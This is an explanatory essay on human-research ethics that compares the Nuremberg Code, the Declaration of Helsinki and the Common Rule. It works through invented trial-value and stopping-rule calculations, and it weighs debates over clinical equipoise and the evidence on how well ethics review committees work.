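If the stimulant works, hospitals might start to expect nurses to take it, or lengthen night shifts because nurses on the drug make fewer mistakes. These could be the most serious consequences of the trial, but the committee must leave them out because they are long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. The text that HHS publishes gives an effect on public policy as an example of such effects.

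There is a good case for this instruction. The members of a hospital's committee have no special ability to predict how employers or governments will use a finding, and nobody elected them to decide whether the public should have it. If they could consider such effects, they could block a study because they disliked the policies its results might support.

The objection is that this makes the assessment lopsided. The committee may count the importance of the knowledge in favour of the trial, which presumably includes safer wards in future, but it may not count longer shifts against it. The commissioners wrote that "members of the larger society" must recognize the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge and procedures, but they set out no procedure for doing so and named nobody specific to do it. Regulators, unions or legislators might consider longer shifts, but none of them has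 to do so before the trial begins. The commissioners also declined to make policy on social experimentation and left the subject to a later body.

The argument from uncertainty justifies more checking than the Common Rule provides. A new intervention's effects on society are often harder to predict than its effects on 160 volunteers, but the ethics committee is responsible only for the volunteers.

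### Nuremberg, Helsinki and the Common Rule compared

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code, differs from the other two mainly in how much it requires after a study. The association has revised it repeatedly, most recently on 19 October 2024. Its *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024) describes the latest revision as a 30-month process. The new version has stronger language on community engagement and global justice, treats consent as an ongoing process and gives new attention to research integrity, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024). The new version also calls for the responsible inclusion of underrepresented groups. This reflects a change in how people think about justice, because leaving a group out of research can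 mean doctors know less about how to treat its members.

| | Nuremberg Code | Declaration of Helsinki | Common Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | American judges, 1947; never revised | World Medical Association, 1964; latest revision 2024 | US government, 1991; major revision 2017 |
| Status | Part of a court's judgment | Statement of professional ethics | Federal regulation |
| Consent | Always essential | Required; a representative may consent for someone who cannot | Required; a representative may consent, and a committee may waive it for some low-risk studies |
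| Review beforehand | None | Ethics committee | Ethics committee |
| Fair choice of subjects | No provision | Protection for vulnerable groups, access for underrepresented ones | Equitable selection |
| After the study | No provision | Publication, access to a treatment that worked, compensation for injury | Not among the approval criteria |

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) compared the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki and the 2009 version of the Common Rule as groundwork for his own conditions for introducing new technology. He sorted each item in the codes under avoiding harm, doing good, respect for autonomy or justice. Nearly every item fitted, but the Nuremberg Code had none under justice. He suggests that this is because the code was a response to Nazi atrocities, which directed attention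 to consent and harm, and because nobody revised it later, when justice received more attention.

This gap is serious because of how researchers chose their subjects in the cases that shocked people. A doctor who experimented only on charity patients, with their informed consent and within the limits on harm, would violate none of the ten points.

Van de Poel's comparison is less reliable about what the Common Rule lacks, because he examined only the rule's criteria for approval. For example, he lists the right to withdraw under Nuremberg and Helsinki but not under the Common Rule, although the rule's section on consent requires researchers to tell subjects that they may leave at any time.

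The United States may move closer to the Declaration of Helsinki on what researchers owe subjects after a study. In August 2026, the National Institutes of Health proposed that researchers it supports should give participants a plain-language summary of the results (Mondaq, *NIH Proposes New Requirement To Share Study Results With Research Participants*, 2026). For trials, the summary would generally be due within about a year after the main data are complete. The agency is taking comments until 26 October.

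### Why bad science is unethical

Emanuel, Wendler and Grady combined the demands of such codes into seven requirements for clinical research. A study must have social or scientific value, scientific validity, fair selection of subjects, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for the people who enrol or consider enrolling. Emanuel and others later added an eighth, collaborative partnership. Van de Poel reports that in this version each requirement is necessary and all eight together are sufficient.

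Consent fits awkwardly into this list, because Emanuel and colleagues also argued that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical research. It is not sufficient because a person can agree to a pointless or reckless experiment. The claim that it is not necessary is easiest to reconcile with the list if a parent or other representative can sometimes consent for the subject, which the Nuremberg Code did not allow.

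They also disagree with van de Poel about why independent review matters. He treats it as a matter of fair procedure, while they justify it by accountability and the need to limit conflicts of interest. The 1969 Tuskegee panel supports their reason, because it was a kind of review procedure and still let the study continue.

Scientific validity is on the list because a study too weak to answer its question cannot justify its risks. In the stimulant trial, the strength of the study depends heavily on the number of subjects. Suppose that 40% of nurses on the placebo would make a serious dosing mistake, and that the drug would halve this to 20%. With n nurses in each group, the typical chance error in the measured difference is √(0.4 × 0.6/n + 0.2 × 0.8/n). This is about 7 percentage points with 80 nurses in each group and 14 with 20. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it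 is at least roughly twice the chance error. The larger trial would therefore detect the 20-point difference about 79% of the time, and the smaller one only about 28%.

In the smaller trial, 40 nurses would lose a night's sleep, and 20 of them would take a drug they did not need, for a study that would probably fail to detect a large benefit. Their consent could not make up for that. A trial can also be too large if it exposes more people than are needed to answer the question.

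The Common Rule's criteria include sound design only as a way to minimize risk. A committee can still reject the smaller trial, because a study unlikely to answer its question offers little important knowledge to justify its risks. The National Institutes of Health may stop more such trials before they reach a committee. Ropes & Gray interpreted the agency's June 2026 plans as a sign that it will scrutinize underpowered or badly designed trials more closely when deciding what to fund.

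## When is it right to expose people to an unproven treatment in order to learn?

The nurses in the stimulant trial risked little more than a bad night. With a deadly disease, patients may die from an untested treatment, or because doctors withhold one that works. An invented example shows how much a trial can be worth in such a case, and what the calculation leaves out.

### The value of a trial

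Suppose 10,000 patients have a disease that half of them will survive. A new treatment is equally likely to raise survival to 60% or to lower it to 45%. If doctors give it to everyone, either 1,000 more patients survive or 500 more die. On average this adds (1,000 − 500)/2 = 250 survivors, but there is an even chance that it causes 500 extra deaths.

Doctors could instead run a trial with 400 of the patients, randomly assigning 200 to the new treatment and 200 to the old one. The other 9,600 would then get the new treatment only if it led by more than 2.5 percentage points. This threshold is midway between the 10-point lead expected if the treatment works and the 5-point deficit expected if it is harmful.

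1. *Patients in the trial.* The new treatment changes survival by +10 or −5 points, or +2.5 on average. Among the 200 who get it, that is 5 extra survivors.
2. *If the treatment works.* The new arm should have 20 more survivors than the old one, with a typical chance error of √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 10. A lead of more than 2.5 points means at least six more survivors, which happens about 93% of the time. The other patients gain 9,600 × 0.10 × 0.93 ≈ 893 survivors.
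3. *If the treatment is harmful.* The new arm should have 10 fewer survivors, and chance turns this into a lead of six or more only about 6% of the time. The other patients lose 9,600 × 0.05 × 0.06 ≈ 29 survivors.
4. *On average.* (893 − 29)/2 + 5 = 437 extra survivors.

Knowing in advance whether the treatment worked would add 500 on average, and a trial of 400 people achieves most of that gain. The trial also cuts the chance that doctors adopt a harmful treatment from 50% to about 3%.

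The result depends heavily on the threshold. By the usual statistical standard, the new treatment would need a lead of about 10 points, which a treatment that worked would reach only about half the time. The same trial would then add about 254 survivors, hardly more than giving the treatment to everyone, though a harmful treatment would almost never pass. The usual remedy is a larger trial, which exposes more people. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) criticizes the standard design for prioritizing control of error rates over the outcomes of patients in the trial.

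The statistician Francis Anscombe proposed this type of calculation in 1963. The result also depends on the "patient horizon", which is statisticians' term for everyone who will get one treatment or the other, inside or outside the trial. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) points out that most people with coronary artery disease will never be in a given trial, whereas a trial in a rare childhood cancer may include a large share of all patients. If the example had only 500 patients, the 400-person trial would add about 9 or 10 survivors, fewer than the 12 or 13 from treating everyone. A trial with 50 patients in each arm would add about 14.

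These sums also assume that the patients outside the trial respond like those inside it, and that they can wait for the result.

### What the calculation leaves out

If the new treatment is harmful, about 10 of the 200 patients who get it will die because they were in the trial. If it works, about 20 of the 200 on the old treatment will die who would have lived on the new one. The total is 437 whether the 400 patients are volunteers, prisoners or people the doctors have deceived. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) reports that critics often say Anscombe's model neglects ethics, and that later statisticians added an "ethical cost" to it. This addition changes how long the trial should run, but it does not determine whom doctors may ask to take part.

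Consent is part of the answer, because it lets a patient refuse to be one of the 400. But a dying patient may agree to almost anything, so research ethics also limits the risk researchers may offer. London (2020), in *Equipoise*, suggests that risks with no medical benefit to the participant should not exceed those society accepts in comparable public service, such as the work of paramedics or volunteer firefighters. The limit could rise with the value of the knowledge, just as firefighters may risk more to save a life than to save a building.

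### Whose uncertainty counts?

A doctor who enrols her patient in the trial lets his treatment be chosen at random, although she owes him the best care she can give. In the example, average survival on the new treatment is 52.5%, halfway between 60% and 45%. A doctor who accepts those odds should therefore prefer the new treatment for every patient.

Charles Fried, the law professor who brought the term "equipoise" into research ethics in 1974, held that a doctor owes each patient complete loyalty, so she may let chance decide the treatment only if she herself thinks the options equally good for that patient. He would not have let a doctor who preferred one treatment enrol anyone in a randomised trial.

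In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) argued that this demand would make trials almost impossible to start or finish. Investigators propose a trial because the new treatment looks promising to them. Even if they start out undecided, the results from the first pair of patients can lead them to favor one treatment, since that pair counts as much in the statistics as the last. One breast cancer trial had collapsed for lack of patients, and its investigators put much of the blame on doctors who already had a preference.

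Freedman proposed "clinical equipoise" instead. At the start of the trial, the expert community must have no consensus about which treatment is better. The trial must also be good enough that a successful result can be expected to settle the matter. A doctor may strongly prefer one treatment, provided she recognizes that competent colleagues prefer the other.

Freedman argued that medical knowledge belongs to the profession. The state licenses doctors for mastering that knowledge, not for guessing well, and courts judge malpractice by what other doctors do. So a doctor's preference for a treatment has no special authority if the evidence is too weak to convince her colleagues, even if she would want that treatment for her own family. Freedman thought she might still have to tell patients about a firm preference, and they could then decline to join the trial.

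London adds that Fried's rule protects nobody when experts disagree. Without a trial, some patients get one treatment and some the other, depending on where they live or who is on duty, and nobody learns which is better. Fried's rule would also permit a pointless trial of two treatments that good evidence already shows to be equal.

A video laryngoscope lets doctors see into the throat while inserting a breathing tube. Some intensive-care doctors were so convinced it was better than the older instrument that they might have thought it unethical to assign patients to the older one. In *Equipoise in Research*, London (2017) discusses a randomized trial that compared the two anyway. The video device did not improve patients' outcomes, and it may have caused more life-threatening complications.

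Clinical equipoise does not require an even split among experts. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, argue that if it is acceptable for 40% of experts to give a treatment to all their patients, it cannot be wrong to give other patients a chance of receiving it. This is persuasive for 40%, but neither they nor London says how small a minority would be enough. Freedman ruled out trials of quack remedies that no expert supports. By his standard, the Tuskegee study was also unethical from the start, because textbooks already recommended treatment.

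### The objection that research is not care

In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue that Freedman was answering the wrong question. They agree that a trial needs an open question, but deny that researchers must therefore never give anyone an inferior treatment. Suppose researchers want to test a new antidepressant against a placebo. The question is open because nobody knows whether the drug works better than the placebo, but clinical equipoise forbids the trial because effective antidepressants already exist.

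Defenders of equipoise would compare a new antidepressant with an existing one. Miller and Brody reply that depression comes and goes and that many patients improve on a placebo, so if both groups do equally well, both drugs may have worked or neither may have.

They also find it odd to call a randomized trial personal care. In ordinary practice, a doctor would be failing her patient if she chose his pills by tossing a coin and did not know which ones she had given him. Trials also include blood tests, scans and lumbar punctures that serve only to measure results. Freedman's followers justify these procedures by the knowledge gained, which leads to an inconsistency. They might allow researchers to leave depressed patients untreated for six weeks to study their brains, but not to give them a placebo for six weeks to test a drug.

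Miller and Brody would judge every risk by a single standard, whether it exploits participants. Under that standard, research may pursue benefits for future patients, but it may not expose participants to excessive risk, however valuable the question.

Paul Miller and Charles Weijer, who defend clinical equipoise, reply that doctors still owe care to sick people who enter a trial. They argue that a doctor should keep a patient out if she has evidence, of a kind that ought to convince her colleagues, that enrolling him would be medically irresponsible. London doubts that this helps, because a rule that requires less than a doctor's ordinary duty does not reconcile research with that duty, while a rule that requires as much brings back Fried's difficulties.

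London concedes part of the objection, since economists and psychologists also run randomized trials and the same study should not face different rules because a physician leads it. He therefore bases equipoise on respect for participants as equals, not on a doctor's special duty. He argues that people share a basic interest in the health and freedom they need to form and pursue plans for their lives. If an illness threatens this interest, researchers must provide care that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend. For conditions such as baldness or mild hay fever, which don't threaten this interest, they may give a consenting patient a placebo even though effective treatments exist.

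This brings the two sides closer, since both would let people accept some risk for the benefit of others. They still differ over serious illness. London would allow a placebo in place of a proven treatment only if no other feasible design could answer the question and the risk stayed within his limit. Miller and Brody would decide case by case, based on the design and participants' reasons for joining. London's rule is safer for very sick patients because it makes it harder for a committee to rationalize an exception.

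Newer trial designs make any version of equipoise harder to apply. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, still support clinical equipoise for conventional phase 3 trials. But some cancer trials now run for years and keep adding treatments, so there is no single starting point for asking whether experts disagree. And if better phase 2 trials predict success too well, experts may no longer be uncertain enough to justify phase 3.

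### Data monitoring committees and stopping rules

Experts may disagree about a treatment when a trial begins, but the results may give them good reason to agree halfway through. Somebody has to check the results before the trial ends, but investigators who saw them might treat or recruit patients differently. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, that is independent of the investigators. Usually only its members and the statisticians who serve them see the interim results for each arm.

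Freedman thought these committees helped guard against bias but did not solve the problem with the older view, which requires the doctor to be undecided. A doctor cannot avoid her duty by arranging not to see the results, just as she cannot refuse to ask for a patient's test results. Under clinical equipoise, the committee instead asks whether any open-minded doctor who saw the results would still favour the other treatment.

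Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the new treatment makes no difference, and the committee checks the results five times, after every 40 patients in each arm. It stops the trial if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A single check would give a false alarm in 5% of such trials. If each of the five checks used a separate group of patients, 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of trials would have at least one false alarm. But each check includes all the earlier patients, so the actual figure is about 14%, nearly three times the rate for a single check.

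The solution is to require stronger evidence than the ordinary threshold does. Stuart Pocock's method (1977) applies the same stricter threshold at every check. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method (1979) starts with an extremely strict threshold and ends close to the ordinary one. The table gives the lead, in percentage points, that either treatment would need to meet the threshold when about half the patients survive.

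| Patients in each arm | Ordinary 5% threshold | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21.9 | 27.0 | 51.0 |
| 80 | 15.5 | 19.1 | 25.5 |
| 120 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| 160 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| 200 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
| False alarms over five checks | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a trial that runs to the end needs a lead only 0.4 points larger than if nobody had checked the results early, but the committee can stop early only for a very large difference. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm, because doctors need less proof to abandon a new treatment than to adopt one.

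A stopping rule fixes such thresholds in advance. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, warn that trials stopped without one can end too late, give biased results and produce more false positives. The committee still needs to use judgment when something unforeseen happens. In their rejoinder, Baas and colleagues cite a review of 1,772 randomized trials published in leading journals before 2005. Only 576, about a third, used a monitoring committee or interim analyses.

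Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the irregular beats. The theory was plausible, and doctors could see on a heart monitor that the beats had become regular. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with placebo and stopped testing both in April 1989 because they were causing harm. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. At the placebo group's death rate, about 34 of the 56 would have lived.

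The first large trial of the AIDS drug AZT stopped early, in September 1986, because the drug was benefiting patients. By then 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The investigators then offered AZT to the placebo group. But only 27 of the 282 patients had completed the planned 24 weeks, so doctors could not learn from the trial how long the benefit would last.

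Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because a trial is most likely to stop when the new treatment looks better than it is by chance. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a trial that stops for benefit at the second check will show a lead of at least 25.5 points, even if the true benefit is 10 points. Stopping also ends the comparison before rare or slow side effects appear. These drawbacks affect future patients, while continuing puts the burden on patients in the trial.

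Instead of stopping a trial, researchers can change the odds so that more of the later patients get whichever treatment is doing better. The statistician Colin Begg calls this "explicitly unethical", because some patients still get the treatment that is behind. London compares the changing odds to a medical community in which doctors gradually change their minds. He thinks it is acceptable to give a patient the treatment that is behind as long as a reasonable minority of doctors would still recommend it.

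### Harms that a trial handles badly

The calculation for the 10,000 patients assumes that doctors can go back to the old treatment if the new one fails. That does not help people who have already suffered permanent damage, such as the 11 children in Beecher's example whose thymus glands surgeons removed. The danger is greater when the harm appears late. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. A trial in Chicago showed in 1953 that it did not work, but the trial followed only the pregnancies, so no monitoring committee could have detected harm that appeared later in the children's lives. In 1971, researchers linked the drug to a rare vaginal cancer in daughters of women who had taken it.

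A trial may also affect people outside it who, like the daughters, have not consented. The live virus in oral polio vaccine can spread from a vaccinated child to other people and, in rare cases, paralyse them. A parent's consent for one child does not cover the neighbours, and a trial that follows only its own participants will not record any illness among the neighbours. If the virus spreads to the unvaccinated control group, that group will also have more illness, so the vaccine will look safer than it is.

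Other effects appear only when many people receive an intervention. Suppose a city randomly offers coaching to 200 of its unemployed residents, and they find work faster than 200 others who got none. If the number of vacancies is fixed, the coached applicants may have taken jobs that others would have had, and coaching everyone would create no extra jobs. A larger trial of the same kind would not reveal this. Researchers would have to coach everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then compare the towns. Antibiotic resistance is even harder to test, because resistant bacteria travel between towns, so no town can serve as an untouched control group.

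## Does ethics review protect people, and what does it cost?

Ethics review also lacks a control group of unreviewed studies, because American universities and hospitals send most of their research on people to a committee and few comparable studies go ahead without review. Researchers could test whether committees prevent harm by letting half of a large set of studies start unreviewed and counting the injuries in both halves, but an ethics committee would have to approve that experiment and probably wouldn't.

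Researchers would need an enormous number of studies to test whether ethics review prevents harm. Suppose that one unreviewed study in 1,000 seriously harms somebody in a way a committee could have foreseen, and that review halves this rate. By the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 47,000 reviewed studies and 47,000 unreviewed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

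Weaker comparisons are possible. Scandals on the scale of Tuskegee seem rarer since Congress acted in 1974, but medical training, the courts and the press have changed too. American institutions can choose not to apply the federal rules to research without federal money, and at least 174 had done so by 2006, according to Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) in *Science Is the Thing*. Comparing their injury rates with those of other institutions would be useful only if they left that research unreviewed, but many may have reviewed it under their own rules.

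It is also hard to decide what counts as a failure of ethics review. Very sick patients die in well-run trials, and researchers can deceive people without injuring them. Committees' mistakes are hard to count because the regulator has not settled what a mistake is. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 American sites randomly assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within accepted guidelines. The babies on less oxygen were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for the health department, found that the lead site's committee had approved a consent form that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. OHRP then paused its enforcement until it could issue guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means, and it was still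 finalizing that guidance in January 2023.

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers studies of how American ethics committees work. Grady said in CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs* that there were 45 such studies from the previous 20 to 30 years, and that none had tried to measure how effective the committees were.

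### What federal auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached much the same conclusion in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how well the about 2,300 committees in the United States protect people. GAO explained that nobody has validated a measure of this. A committee's contribution is also hard to separate from those of the investigator, the sponsor and the hospital.

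Instead, the two agencies inspect committees to see whether they follow the regulations. From 2010 to 2021, OHRP completed about seven inspections a year, covering less than 1% of the committees it oversees. The FDA averaged 133, but only 4% of its inspections found violations serious enough for official action. OHRP found violations in 52% of its 29 routine inspections. The two rates are not directly comparable, because OHRP's includes lesser violations. But OHRP's inspectors are also more thorough. They read the files of 30 to 50 studies and watch a committee meet, while the FDA's inspectors read the files of up to three studies.

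The most common failings cited in the FDA's warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures. A committee can keep perfect minutes and still approve a reckless trial, so these inspections provide little evidence about safety.

The independence of review committees is also less secure than the rules suggest. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, a quarter of the university committee members with a conflict of interest said they had voted on a study it affected. Commercial committees, which researchers or drug companies pay to review their studies, reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Most of the experts GAO interviewed praised the efficiency of commercial committees, but most also worried about the influence of private investors. Three thought for-profit committees might approve studies quickly to please a client.

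GAO suggested several substitutes for a direct measure of protection, including surveys of participants, audits by members of other committees, and mock protocols. The last may be the most informative. Someone could send 100 committees the same invented study with a hidden danger, such as a drug that interacts badly with a common medicine, and count how many notice it. A second version without the danger would show how often committees object without good reason. The health department consulted experts on such ideas in 2023 and 2024. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, although it acknowledges that the department adopted no new measure.

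### Many committees, one study

When a study ran at several hospitals, each hospital's committee used to review the same plan, which accidentally tested how consistent the committees were. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an attempt to get approval for an observational study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full committee, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

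Smaller comparisons show similar disagreement. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* describes a project in which researchers watched heart operations at five hospitals and interviewed staff about hazards. One committee exempted the project, while another reviewed it in full and required verbal consent from patients and staff. Approval took six weeks to six months. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers took two protocols already approved by the coordinating centres' own committees and sent them to 35 committees. Final decisions took a median of 38.5 days, with a range of 0 to 139.

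Committees at clinics in a single federal health system reviewed the same observational study, and their decisions ranged from exemption to rejection. Some of them must have misapplied the rules. Committees can have good reasons to differ, since one hospital's patients may be frailer than another's, but that can hardly explain such a wide range of decisions on a study that involved only observation.

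Some of the delay occurs before committees receive an application. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed a quality-improvement study through 14 committees. Approval took 14 days on average, but the local investigators had taken 45 days to submit their applications. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and conflicting interpretations of the regulations may have slowed the investigators down.

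There is less evidence about what the extra reviews achieve. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study in which researchers at nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages with each other and their committees, but the essential procedures never changed substantially. The researchers concluded that the reviews had "no discernible impact" on protection. They also note that no participant was harmed, but this is weak support because an observational study would probably have harmed nobody anyway.

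Charles Lidz and colleagues observed 20 committee panels at ten large medical institutions as they reviewed 104 protocols. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. In half of the reviews, they did not compare risks with benefits. When a study carried more than minimal risk, they did not discuss how to reduce it in 21% of reviews. Members may have considered these matters silently while reading the files. But the Common Rule requires a committee to make these judgments, while a lawyer could have corrected the consent forms.

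### The Michigan checklist

Intensive-care doctors often deliver drugs through a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. Bacteria can follow the tube into the blood, and the infection can kill. In 2004, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University began a project with the Michigan hospital association to prevent these infections in more than 100 intensive-care units.

The doctors were to follow five steps that infection experts already recommended: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, cover the patient and themselves with sterile drapes and clothing, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove catheters that were no longer needed. A nurse followed along with a checklist and could stop a doctor who skipped a step. The hospitals counted infections and sent the figures to the researchers.

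Pronovost and his colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in December 2006. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, a drop of about 82%. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

The Johns Hopkins ethics committee had classed the project as exempt. After an anonymous complaint, OHRP decided in 2007 that this was wrong, because the researchers had changed care to study the effects, which made the project research on human subjects. It should have had proper ethics review, including at the Michigan hospitals, and someone should have addressed consent. Johns Hopkins suspended data collection, but doctors could keep using the checklist.

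The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande attacked the decision in the New York Times that December, and a public outcry followed. In February 2008, OHRP announced that the Michigan work could continue without review because the hospitals were now using the checklist only to improve care. It said the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent, but it did not withdraw its finding that the project was research.

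Under OHRP's interpretation, a hospital could introduce the checklist without review as long as nobody studied whether it worked. Hospitals also didn't need a committee's approval to keep their old practices, under which patients were getting far more infections. The Belmont Report's distinction between practice and research therefore made it harder to learn whether care was safe than to continue without knowing. Counting infections added almost no risk for patients, though the records needed to stay confidential.

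Quality-improvement projects can still need review. If the checklist had included an untried antiseptic, patients would have had good reason to want outside review, whether or not anyone planned to publish. A rule based on uncertainty would depend on how new and how dangerous the change was, and Pronovost's five steps were neither new nor dangerous.

The Michigan project had no control group, so some of the fall in infections may have had other causes. When English hospitals later introduced a similar programme in stages, infections also fell in units that had not yet started it.

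Committees have since found ways to avoid such trouble, partly through how they decide what counts as research. *Cluster randomized trial of a multilevel evidence-based quality improvement approach* describes a trial at 12 medical centres for veterans. A central committee ruled that the centres were not engaged in research, because the change in care was quality improvement and the researchers did all the research elsewhere. A single local committee could then review most of the surveys and interviews.

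### Lives lost to delay

Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, want the deaths of patients while researchers wait for approval to be counted among the harms of ethics review. In a 2011 article, they proposed estimating the number of these deaths from how many deaths a treatment prevents each year and how long review delays it. In his book *The Censor's Hand* (2015), Schneider argues that the whole system does more harm than good.

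Suppose a new treatment will prevent 2,000 deaths a year. Delaying it by three months then means 500 more people die. Most studies find nothing so valuable, but if one in 200 does, the delay causes an average of 2.5 deaths per study. On these invented figures, review would have to prevent more than 2.5 deaths per study to be worthwhile, which seems impossible when most studies cause no deaths. Even experiments that sound alarming can be quite safe. Morris and colleagues report that more than 15,000 volunteers let researchers infect them with diseases such as malaria and cholera between 1980 and 2021, and that none of them died. But ethics review may have helped keep those volunteers safe.

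The estimate assumes that a study could have started three months earlier without review, but often it could not, because the researchers were also waiting for money, staff or supplies. The estimate is also a better argument for fast review than for no review. If committees took three weeks, the estimated loss in the example would fall from 2.5 lives per study to about 0.6. Committees also exist to stop researchers from deceiving people, a benefit that a count of lives leaves out.

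Defenders of review add that its main benefit may be to deter researchers from proposing harmful studies. A doctor who knows that strangers will read her plan is unlikely to propose withholding penicillin from people with syphilis, and the committee's files would not show that it had prevented anything. This is plausible, but review may also deter good studies. Peggy Mason, one of Morris's co-authors, wanted to test the nerves of students whom lightning had struck on a hiking trip. They would be on campus only briefly, approval never came, and she gave up. Other researchers may have abandoned good ideas without applying.

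### The objection from social science

In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argues that American officials extended rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and surveys without adequately consulting social scientists or showing that such work did much harm. Interviews differ from drug trials in that an adult can refuse to answer a question they dislike, whereas a patient cannot easily judge a drug's dangers.

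Consent procedures can even create a danger. In *From Inside Ethics Review Boards* (Tapscott, 2026), Morshed Mannan, who directs research ethics at Edinburgh Law School, discusses how a signed consent form can put a Rohingya refugee at risk. The signature is meant to document respect for the refugee, but it also records who spoke to the researcher.

The revised Common Rule partly meets Schrag's objection. It no longer counts journalism, oral history and similar work about particular individuals as research, and it exempts many surveys and interviews. But conversation can still do harm, as the refugee's case also shows. In 2025, lawyers sued over the University of Tennessee committee's decision to bar Idil Issak, a doctoral student, from interviewing people about the abuse of domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates. *Silencing Scholarship* (2025), by the New Civil Liberties Alliance,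 the group behind the lawsuit, presents the project as purely interviews and speech. A worker whose employer found out about such an interview might still suffer for it, so the committee had reason to ask about the risk, whether or not it was right to refuse.

Other critics accuse committees of policing ideas. Honeycutt and Weiss, in *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, cite a 1985 study by Stephen Ceci and colleagues, who found tentative evidence that committees were more likely to block proposals on politically sensitive subjects than similar proposals on less sensitive ones. They also describe an experiment by David Levari and colleagues in which ordinary people acted as committee members. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier. Real members have training and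 regulations to guide them, so their standards may not shift in the same way. If they did, objections would not decline as dangerous studies became rarer.

### The Mudd Code and other reforms

Morris and colleagues, all academics or physicians, have proposed the Mudd Code, a set of ten principles to restrain ethics committees. Committees would record their deliberations and open them to the public, name their reviewers, decide within three weeks and publish figures on their speed. They would have to justify every demand by one of the Belmont principles, and treat risks no greater than those of daily life as effectively nonexistent. They could not reassess science that other specialists had already reviewed, and a science advocate would attend every meeting.

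The proposal rests mostly on the authors' own experiences. Evan Morris wanted to be a subject in his own brain-scanning study while his students watched. The committee asked, "How will the investigator consent himself?" and approved the plan only after the semester ended. Another committee would not let Mason publish the first name of a law graduate who cannot feel touch or pain, even though she wanted people to know it. These decisions look foolish, but frustrated investigators chose the stories, so we can't infer from them how often committees behave like this.

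The deadline and the duty to give reasons would make committees easier to hold to account. The ban on reassessing science is harder to defend, because specialists who review a grant judge whether the work is worth funding and may not notice that a smaller dose or fewer subjects would answer the question. The code also makes autonomy "paramount", whereas the Belmont Report did not rank its principles and would sometimes keep a willing prisoner out of a study. Committees would publish figures on delays, approvals and revisions but not on the harm they prevent, so faster committees would look better even if they prevented less harm.

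In March 2026, the Academic Freedom Alliance, a group of university teachers, backed the code. Its *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026) called committees' mission creep an "ongoing threat to academic freedom". This support is not independent, because Morris chaired the drafting committee and his three co-authors sat on it.

Even the code acknowledges that research could collapse if volunteers lost their trust in it. Defenders of review would say that this trust depends on outsiders being able to reject a study. The evidence that scandals destroy trust is stronger than the evidence that committees create it. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker found in 2018 that older Black men saw doctors less after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, and that more of them died. If committees prevent even a few such scandals, they may save lives far outside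 the studies they review, but nobody knows how many scandals they prevent.

The government has responded to complaints about delay mainly by exempting more low-risk research and requiring a single committee to review most federally funded studies at several sites. Having one review instead of 43 removes most of the duplication and all of the disagreement between committees. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* points out that a single review can still involve delay, because institutions have to choose the committee and agree to give up their own review.

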